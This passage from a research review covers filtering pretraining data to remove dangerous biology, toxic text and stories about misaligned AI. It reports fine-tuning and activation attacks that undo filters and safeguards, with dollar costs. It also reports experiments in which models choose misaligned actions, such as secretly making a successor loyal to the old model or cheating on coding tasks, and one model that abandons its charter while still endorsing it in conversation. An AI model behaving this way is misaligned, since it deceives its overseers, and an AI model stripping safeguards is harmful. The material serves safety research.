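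The differences between the filters are too small to rank them. The first test has 868 questions, so a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the filtered models are within 3 points of one another. The higher general average in the third row is weak evidence of broad improvement, because nearly all of the gain came from one test of predicting a passage's last word. But every filter in the table removed much of the targeted knowledge, with little effect on broad tests.

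Circuit breaking worked as well as filtering before anyone tampered with the models. It lowered scores slightly more than filtering when the questions listed the answer options, and slightly less when each option was scored separately. It also held up better when the prompt included a series of solved questions, though filtering held up better on average against text strings that an algorithm designed to draw out the answers. On this evidence, a company would have little reason to prefer filtering if it could be sure nobody would fine-tune its model.

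The team also tried to go beyond deletion by teaching the models false biology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, rewrote the dangerous papers. One version contained errors that a layperson would not notice, and the other replaced much of the content with school-level cell biology. The researchers mixed the rewritten papers into the mid-training data. The false papers seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Because each paper was rewritten separately, the papers may also have contradicted one another too much to leave a coherent false belief.

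### How the models responded to fine-tuning

To simulate an attacker, the team fine-tuned every model on scientific papers about the removed subjects. The WMDP questions were drawn from these same papers, so the material was very well suited to the test. The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than in any of the ten or so earlier studies the team compared.

The circuit-broken models returned to the level of the unfiltered model after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but stayed noticeably below that level to the end. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold advantage over post-training safeguards. In their summary, they describe their focus as "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness", and they don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. They hope resistance will be enough against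 people who have little data.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly failed here too. Those articles could hardly have taught the models advanced virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The filtered models' scores did not change. This matters to open-weight developers even without an attack, because users often fine-tune models for legitimate reasons, such as adapting them to a company's documents, and could remove a post-training safeguard without meaning to.

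In this round of tests, filtered models were vulnerable to an algorithm that changed their activations directly. Under this attack, they gave many more correct answers when the options were shown together, but not when the options were given separately. The team thinks the attack may have brought out general skill at multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it less vulnerable both to this attack and to prompts containing solved questions, so the two methods work better together than either does alone.

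The study's experiments show that a filtered model can still learn the removed subject, but slowly. The University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025), goes further than this. In it, co-author Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts.

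### When the knowledge is in the prompt

A model can use information it has never trained on if someone puts it in the prompt or a search tool retrieves it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of papers on the removed subjects and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question was meant to be one that experts could answer from memory but other people could answer only with the abstract, which would make the answer obvious. They tested the models once without the abstracts and once with them.

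The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with them. The small remaining gap may mean that background knowledge helps a model understand an abstract. Circuit breaking did much better than filtering when the abstracts were supplied, because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking therefore resisted both kinds of test. But none of the safeguards, alone or combined, worked when the team both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

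How serious this is depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model gives people limited help if it merely repeats information they could easily find themselves. This is a fair point about looking up single facts, which is most of what the questions tested. But a model that reads dozens of papers, identifies where they conflict and combines them into a working plan offers much more than a search engine. Nobody has tested whether a filtered model can do this as well as an unfiltered one.

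A company that hosts its own model could use the same property by keeping dangerous details out of the weights and putting them in a database that only approved users' sessions can search. It could then withdraw someone's access without retraining the model.

A separate worry is that a model could work out the missing knowledge. One commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* argued that a model which understands physics and chemistry could derive how a bomb works from a description of what it has to do, without ever using the word. General texts such as news reports and fiction also contain traces of the removed subject. The model would use its general reasoning to reconstruct the knowledge, so preventing this would mean weakening that reasoning. The commenter conceded that language models might never become good at this kind of invention. The Deep Ignorance models were too weak to settle the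 question, and the objection has become stronger as models have become better at reasoning.

### Filtering protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on a different kind of model, the protein language model, at a range of sizes. These models learn to fill in hidden amino acids in the chains that make up proteins. Biologists use them to predict, for instance, whether a mutation will make a protein work better or worse. Such predictions are useful for designing vaccines but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

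The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters and followed the design of ESM-2, a popular model family. Each was trained on about 315 billion tokens. The broadest filter removed every viral protein and any close relative from other organisms (4.8% of the data). The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%). Filtering was much cleaner than it is with web text because databases record which organism a protein comes from.

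Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196. With the second-broadest filter, which removed all viral proteins but kept their non-viral relatives, it rose by 0.071. For non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with that filter. These results agree with Rathi and Radford's finding that filters have a larger effect on larger models.

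However, the effect varied widely between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for roughly three quarters of the measured loss in predicting viral sequences. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that predictions of mutation effects had worsened. For the influenza family, the correlation fell by just 0.018. A developer who looked only at the average would overestimate the filter's protection against influenza.

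The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins and measured how much computation they needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The figures below are for predicting the hidden parts of viral proteins, on the group that took longest to recover. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations, and the dollar amounts assume the study's price of $4 an hour for an H100, a common AI chip.

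| Model size | Computation needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million parameters | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion parameters | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–$79 |

Even $79 is less than half a percent of what the compute cost of pretraining the largest model would be at the same rate. Performance on the more worrying proteins also recovered sooner. In the 650-million-parameter model, restoring performance on pathogens of special concern took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6. Performance on most other viruses that infect humans had recovered by the first check, at a cost of $2 or less.

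An attacker might be able to recover part of a filtered capability without the removed data. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which no filter would have excluded. This alone closed 63% of the gap in predicting viral mutations between the filtered model and the unfiltered model, which had not been fine-tuned on such measurements. Fine-tuning the Deep Ignorance models on Wikipedia articles had no comparable effect, probably because the measurements taught the exact skill being tested, while the articles had little to do with virology. This suggests that fine-tuning on harmless data is a weak test of a filter unless the data comes from a closely related subject.

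Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models took more computation to restore, both because each token takes more computation and because the models needed more tokens. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to relearn medicine. Part of the disagreement may arise because Maiwald and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of pretraining text, while Rathi and Radford increased it with model size. In Rathi and Radford's series, the share could fall even if the number of tokens needed to relearn medicine rose.

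The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and gave it much less pretraining than the original ESM-2 models received. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have shown a larger effect. The tests also measure prediction, and no one has established how much a given gain in prediction would help someone make a virus.

### Durable by comparison, cheap in dollars

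Maiwald and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that a filter takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning to undo than a post-training safeguard. They also estimate that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 in compute. Both can be true, because a filter can be much harder to undo than a post-training safeguard and still be within an attacker's budget.

The four fine-tuning attacks on a Deep Ignorance model took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Maiwald and colleagues estimate about 10 chip-hours for one attack that adjusts all the parameters, which comes to $50 at $5 per chip-hour. At the same rate, an attack of 300 steps, enough to undo many post-training safeguards, would cost about $1.50. Attacking the filtered model therefore costs over 30 times as much, though the amount is still small.

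However, the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran cost about $50, and it did not fully return the filtered models to the unfiltered level. Nobody has measured the cost of full recovery. If it took ten times as much training, it would cost $500, and for a model ten times as large it might cost $5,000 or more, but neither sum would stop a determined group.

Filtering also isn't always orders of magnitude harder to undo than post-training safeguards. In Rathi and Radford's tests, undoing a filter that deleted whole documents took only one and a half times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU. The two studies differ in subject, filter and attack, and it isn't clear which result is more typical.

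The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has a suitable collection of papers and knows how to fine-tune a language model, and these requirements may matter more than the computing. The attack in the Deep Ignorance tests used more than 24,000 papers that experts had already picked out, and researchers have to register to get them. Someone starting from nothing would have to find and sort such papers first. The need to collect data is weak protection for protein models, since most viral sequences are in public databases. But when the filter in the protein experiments removed only some viral families, the loss was mostly confined to those families, so the models could not make up for missing data by learning from related viruses. Restricting access to the most dangerous sequences would therefore make a filtered model harder to restore. For this reason, Maiwald and colleagues recommend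 controlling access to the data or the models alongside filtering.

Attackers may need less and less technical skill to get around filtering. The research organisation GovAI treats help from language models in removing safeguards from biological models as a separate risk. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filters on open models as slowing or deterring attackers, but not blocking them, where the data is public. A coding agent that can set up a fine-tuning run spares its user most of the technical work. A filter would then mainly stop people who do not try very hard and people who cannot get the data.

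### The argument over closed models

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a 2026 post on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering has an advantage other approaches lack, because if a model really knew nothing about a dangerous subject, neither a jailbreak nor the theft of its weights would matter much.

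But Wei wrote that removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what Anthropic's models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected models to rely less on memory as they became better at using tools to do their own research. Anthropic had also tried filtering the data that teaches this kind of research, but did not find the result reassuring enough. It preferred classifiers that screen requests and answers, because it could update them when a new jailbreak appeared.

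This does not contradict the 33% relative reduction that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025, because that was a drop of only about three percentage points.

Kyle O'Brien, Deep Ignorance's lead author, replied that the post left out details other researchers would need to judge it. It gave no figures for how much dangerous ability each filter had removed or how much related knowledge the models had lost. It also did not describe the filters or say whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted text with harmless biology. O'Brien considered such replacement important because it had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge in the Deep Ignorance models. The post also left unclear which of Wei's statements came from experiments and which were predictions.

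The published evidence on precision supports O'Brien, but Wei has the more relevant models. The Deep Ignorance filters separated dangerous from ordinary biology fairly well, but they were tested in models with 6.9 billion parameters and on multiple-choice questions. Anthropic has to worry about models that plan experiments and solve problems over many steps, and a filter that works on multiple-choice questions might fail on those tasks. O'Brien has also acknowledged that OpenAI reported negative results, which are hard to reconcile with the positive ones from EleutherAI and Anthropic, and has called for public studies of how filtering behaves as models grow.

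Filtering can still help when a model can find the removed knowledge online, because other safeguards rarely work perfectly or fail completely. The more general argument against filtering is that even with a perfect filter, the developer would need another safeguard, such as a classifier, to stop the model from using what it found online. The filter would then seem unnecessary if that safeguard worked and wouldn't help if it failed. But if a classifier misses one request in a hundred, those misses do less harm when the model has to search for every detail, because each search gives the developer another chance to notice. A classifier on the company's servers also does nothing about stolen weights.

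To avoid disadvantaging scientists, O'Brien proposed the same two-model solution as Rathi and Radford. More than 99% of users would get the filtered model, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use a copy trained further on the removed text.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it gives a model one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants a second set has to train a second model. The company considers that prohibitively expensive at the size of leading models. O'Brien's proposal would avoid most of the expense because the two versions would share their pretraining. If the removed text made up about 8% of the corpus, as in the strict Deep Ignorance filter, training on it once would add about 8% to the pretraining computation. The developer would still have to carry out post-training and safety testing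 twice. The harder filtering makes it for a model to relearn the removed material, the more training the scientists' version will need.

Anthropic's alternative is to confine knowledge of each dangerous subject to a part of the network that the developer can switch off, as Roland and colleagues did. The company has not used this method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for anyone to separate them, which would be a problem for both this method and filtering.

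Wei and O'Brien disagree less than it appears. Wei was writing about models that Anthropic hosts, where it can use classifiers and monitoring, and O'Brien accepts that the value of filtering is debatable for those models. O'Brien is mainly concerned with open-weight models, which have no such protection once someone has downloaded them. Wei also thought filtering might be worthwhile for subjects with few legitimate uses, such as research papers on how developers keep AI systems under control. O'Brien has a related interest in whether developers could remove knowledge of computer hacking without making a model worse at ordinary programming, since many methods of controlling AI depend on computer security.

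### What developers disclose

Developers usually describe filtering in a sentence or two. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to the card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, with the filters it had built for GPT-4o. O'Brien and colleagues found this description vague, along with those in other 2025 documents, including the technical report for Google's open Gemma 3 models and the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

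Results that Reflection published in November 2026 give a rough idea of how much dangerous knowledge the gpt-oss filter left behind. The company compared Beam with 12 other open models, including gpt-oss-120b, on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Each of the 100 questions lists several statements, and a model must select all the true ones and no false ones. A score of 31% is higher than the median expert biologist gets on questions in their own field. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, so gpt-oss-120b scored at least 17 points above 31% despite the filtering. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, no one outside OpenAI can tell how much the filter lowered the score, if at all. Some of the answers may also have come from reasoning, which is harder to filter out than facts.

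Beam had the highest score, although the top five models were within a point of one another. Reflection is more specific than most developers about what it filtered. It removed duplicates, sexual content and certain kinds of personal data, and deferred filters for particular harms to future models. None of these filters would remove a virology paper, so preventing misuse of Beam's biological knowledge depends mostly on refusal training, the kind of safeguard that users of an open-weight model can most easily undo.

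Reflection nevertheless rates the biological risk from Beam as limited, because comparable open models are already available and releasing one more changes little. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, none has a reason to filter first, and the level of knowledge that counts as already available rises with each new model.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies reveal so little about their training data because they want to keep their methods from competitors and fear copyright lawsuits. Safety is a third reason, since a full list of removed documents would give an attacker the collection needed to undo the filter, so the Deep Ignorance team did not release its own. But a developer can do as that team did and describe its definition of dangerous text, the share of documents it removed, and the test scores with and without the filter, without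 releasing the documents.

European rules encourage filtering without requiring it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a safety measure, along with monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and training it to refuse. Its example of data to filter is data that could lead to undesirable tendencies in a model, not weapons knowledge. Companies that sign also commit to measures that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how they release the model. Open-weight developers will find that condition hard to meet with refusal training alone. But the Code does not specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard has to withstand, so a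 company and a regulator could disagree about whether a filter that costs $50 to attack is robust enough.

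## Removing toxic text and stories of misaligned AI from pretraining data

Bad conduct is harder to filter out than dangerous knowledge. A model needs precise facts to help someone alter a virus, and relatively few documents contain them, but it could learn to be abusive from almost any large forum. Filtering can also backfire, because a model trained without any examples of abuse may not recognise it. Models need to recognise insults to moderate comments, and malicious requests to refuse them.

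O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can durably suppress knowledge but not what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. They suspect this explains why their biology filter worked while filters for toxic text have had mixed results. Experiments on propensities have mostly used abusive language and writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power.

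### Producing and recognising toxic text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared filtering with two controls applied during text generation. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the web corpus C4. To filter it, they scored each document from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on online comments, and deleted those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, and the strictest, 0.05, kept 22%.

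The other two controls were an output filter and a method called PPLM. The unfiltered model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, and the output filter took the first one that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. If none qualified, it took the least toxic. PPLM adjusted the model's internal state as it wrote to steer it away from toxic language.

Each model continued each prompt 25 times. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

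| Safeguard | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 63% | 28% |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 8% | 1% |

Filtering the model's output worked better than deleting 78% of the training corpus, even though the test favoured the training filter, because Perspective API both chose the text to delete and scored the results. Using both filters worked best. The output filter also needs no retraining, though the model may have to generate each answer up to four times.

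The model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Filtering raised its loss by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. A classifier that detected toxicity from the model's internal activity also did slightly worse, with its F1 score falling from 0.78 to 0.73.

Human raters agreed that all these methods reduced toxicity. But after strong filtering, they judged most outputs that still had very high toxicity scores to be harmless. Among outputs from the most heavily filtered model that the classifier rated as toxic, about 30% contained the word "gay". Further reductions in the score may therefore mean that a model avoids certain subjects rather than that it has become less abusive.

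Two years later, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how filtering affects a model's ability to recognise toxic text. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text, then fine-tuned them on labelled examples of toxic and harmless posts. The more toxic text the researchers had removed, the less the models wrote and the worse they were at identifying it. Fine-tuning on the labelled posts did not make up for the text removed from pretraining.

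The models that identified toxicity best were trained on data from an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents. Removing the least toxic 8% of C4 also raised average performance on unrelated question-answering tasks by 1.7%, whereas removing the most toxic 5% lowered it by 0.7% and the most toxic 39% by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues caution that models trained on filtered data may do worse because they have less text to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the inverse filter also removed text and performance rose.

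Part of the reason may be that toxic text is often high-quality text. Books had the highest toxicity scores of any source in the study, and they also scored high for quality. When the team left books out of another corpus, the Pile, the models wrote less toxic text but also became worse at detecting it and at answering questions. A quality filter improved the models' answers and their detection of toxicity but made their own writing more toxic. Longpre and colleagues conclude that no single filter suits every purpose, and that developers who want a model to detect abuse should use an inverse filter.

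### Adding toxic text to make it easier to suppress

Few people use a model straight from pretraining, so its toxicity at that stage matters less than how well developers can correct it afterwards. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pretraining a model on more toxic text makes it easier to correct.

Their reasoning starts from how a network represents concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap like this:

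entanglement of A = the largest value of |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between A's direction and another concept's direction

The result is 0 if A is at right angles to every other concept and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. For example, if a model was trained on little abusive text, its direction for toxicity might lie close to its direction for slang, and steering it away from toxicity would also stop it from using slang. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, features that were rare in the training data started out more entangled than the rest. As the team added examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

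The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The team trained every version on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestrained discussion. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points, and the team trained two models on each mixture.

The team trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of each attention head, a component that passes information between words, to see how the models represented toxicity. In the model trained with 25% 4chan data, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average than in the model trained on C4 alone, and probes on more heads distinguished toxic from harmless text very well. About 11 of the 50 vocabulary items closest to its direction for toxicity were toxic words,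 compared with about 6 in the C4 model.

Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One of these, steering, shifts the activations of 30 selected attention heads away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. The table compares the model trained without 4chan data and the one trained with 10% on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

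| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

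Without correction, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic. After every kind of correction, it was less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, although supervised fine-tuning made only a small difference. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data. Above that proportion, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the C4-only model.

The steering results are less impressive because steering also damaged the models' general ability. Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text to 3.23 in the 4chan model and 2.88 in the clean one. Medium steering raised the 4chan model's loss to 2.85, about the same as strong steering did in the clean model. At these similar losses, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The preference-tuning result is stronger evidence,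 because toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts more than halved while the loss hardly changed.

The team also attacked the steered models with an algorithm that searches for text to provoke harmful answers. The attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to large models. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens exposes it to a tiny fraction of the text, including toxic text, used to train commercial models. A model trained on trillions of tokens might form a clear concept of toxicity even if its developer removed most of the toxic pages. Larger models also have many more dimensions, which could reduce the overlap between concepts. Li and colleagues don't establish how model size affects their results, and they advise developers to find the right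 proportion of toxic text by experiment.

The experiment also started from C4, which had already gone through a word filter, so the model trained without 4chan posts had less abuse in its training data than it would have had with raw web text. The result therefore gives developers a reason not to remove every abusive page, but a weaker reason to add more.

### The parts of Safety Pretraining

Maini and colleagues looked for a way to expose a model to harmful material without teaching it to imitate that material. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that two classifiers had scored from 0 (safe) to 5. When the classifiers disagreed, the higher score counted, so that the filter would miss as little as possible. They then combined several treatments:

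- **Rewriting.** A language model rewrote moderately unsafe pages to add context and explain the risks. One page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. This produced 100 billion tokens in 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures.
- **Refusals.** A model turned the worst pages, those with scores of 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why.
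- **Moral education.** A model rewrote those dialogues as articles of the kind found on educational websites.
- **Harmfulness tags.** Software inserted a special marker at random places in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations, drops the half most likely to lead to the marker and keeps the most probable of the rest.

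All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards they all rarely complied with such requests, and differences appeared only when the team fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems. This fine-tuning made the model with standard pretraining comply almost four times as often. The table shows how often each model complied after the fine-tuning, with each row adding one treatment to the row above.

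| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| With refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| With moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| With harmfulness tags | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. But this filter deleted every page with a score above 0, including mildly unsafe ones, so the comparison does not show what would happen if a developer removed only the worst pages.

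Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain, but in their figures its gain is the smallest of the four additions. Moral education might have helped more if the refusals it was based on had not been added first. The tags brought the largest gain, but only when the model learned them during pretraining. A model trained on the tags only in instruction tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% for the model trained on them throughout. This fits Korbak and colleagues' results with conditional training.

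A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that the best time to start these interventions depends on how the model will generate text. Starting at the beginning of pretraining was best with the search that avoids the tag. With ordinary generation, models resisted later fine-tuning best when the safety data was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. The paper suggests that a model may benefit from learning from general, safe text first.

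O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, one with standard pretraining and one whose pretraining data had gone through the safety filter. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, and separately prompted them with examples of compliance. They used GPT-4o to grade the answers to 250 new requests.

The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the standard one, and it was much more vulnerable to the prompts with examples. Circuit breaking protected both models well, but teaching them to comply incompetently did not. These results fit O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis about propensities, although they warn that findings from such small models may not hold for large ones. The test also provides little evidence about the rewriting, refusals and tags, which produced most of the effect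 in the original study.

Rathi and Radford's models learned to refuse medical questions more readily after token removal, so missing knowledge does not always make refusal harder to learn. But medical questions have a distinctive vocabulary, whereas someone can ask for help with harassment or fraud in everyday words.

### Stories about misaligned AI

Novels, news reports and safety research often describe AI systems that lie, resist being shut down or take over the world. A model trained on these texts may learn to expect such behaviour from an AI assistant, and may then behave the same way when a prompt gives it that role. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Geodesic Research and collaborators, calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from the researcher Alex Turner. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

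The team compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. For another, a blocklist removed most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The other two were trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents (about 1% of the data), such as news articles, lectures and film plots. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

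The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it share its developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the old model's values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and a textbook on AI safety. The synthetic documents described situations from the article questions only, so the textbook questions tested whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training. Choosing at random would give 50%.

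| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding examples of AI behaving well helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. According to the paper, these examples often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. The filtered model had read almost nothing, good or bad, about how an AI might act in such situations.

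The evidence that stories of misaligned AI cause misaligned behaviour is weaker. Adding millions of these stories to the training data raised misaligned choices by six points on questions that matched the stories, and had no such effect on other questions. Filtering had a larger effect, but the filter removed discussion of AI in general, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from removing the stories.

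All four models then received the same post-training, which used over two million example conversations followed by preference tuning. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good stories. The model trained on extra bad stories did better than the unfiltered one after post-training. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, more exposure to bad conduct seems to have made that conduct easier to correct.

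Post-training might have narrowed the gap further with more suitable data. Its safety examples dealt mostly with toxicity and requests for dangerous help, while the questions tested for deception and the pursuit of power. The questions are also a limited measure, since choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools.

Adding examples is easier to implement than filtering because it can be done late in training. In one version, the team used good stories only in the last 1% of training before post-training. The finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, almost as rarely as the model trained on such stories throughout (13.2%). A developer can therefore apply the method to an existing model, or try a new set of stories, without repeating months of work. According to a forum post about *Alignment Pretraining*, later fine-tuning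 on harmless data also moves models back towards their behaviour before post-training. This is an advantage for a model whose earlier training included good examples.

The good stories reduced general ability somewhat. Across seven standard tests, the unfiltered model averaged 49%, the filtered model 48%, and the models trained with good stories between 45% and 47%. The stories also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

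Although the filter helped, one member of the team said in an online discussion that they did not expect to recommend removing discussion of AI from pretraining data. The main worry was that models would understand AI much less well. They might then be less useful for alignment research, and give policymakers and the public poor advice about the risks of building superintelligent systems. A commenter on the *Alignment Pretraining* post suspected that the filter would indirectly cause other kinds of misalignment, even if its direct effect was good. Some researchers would still remove a narrower category of text, about how developers test and oversee AI systems.

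### Tests on larger models

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks that pretraining has only a "minority influence" on how aligned a model ends up and that post-training matters much more. Two studies from 2026 tested this by training larger models on similar documents and following them through later training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March, used the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason on mathematics and coding problems, mainly with reinforcement learning, and left out safety training so that it would not mask the stories' effect.

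On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the first study. On more realistic conversations, the two models trained on stories behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. The models did not differ significantly on average in tests where they acted as agents, such as coding tasks they could pass only by cheating.

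On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the model trained on stories about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on stories about well-behaved AI. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story may make alignment more noticeable to a model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. But the stories might instead make a model better at recognising when someone is testing it, which OpenAI did not check. The company notes that using more stories, or introducing them earlier, might have worked better.

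Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships and crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained their largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow the charter. They then trained it to do the job with 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show which motive was the right one.

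When the researchers later made the two motives conflict, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, and the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

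The documents also did little to teach rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, training on documents about the charter raised obedience to the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing a dispatcher applying them. In a different model, replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning cut the documents' effect on behaviour from 34% to 8%.

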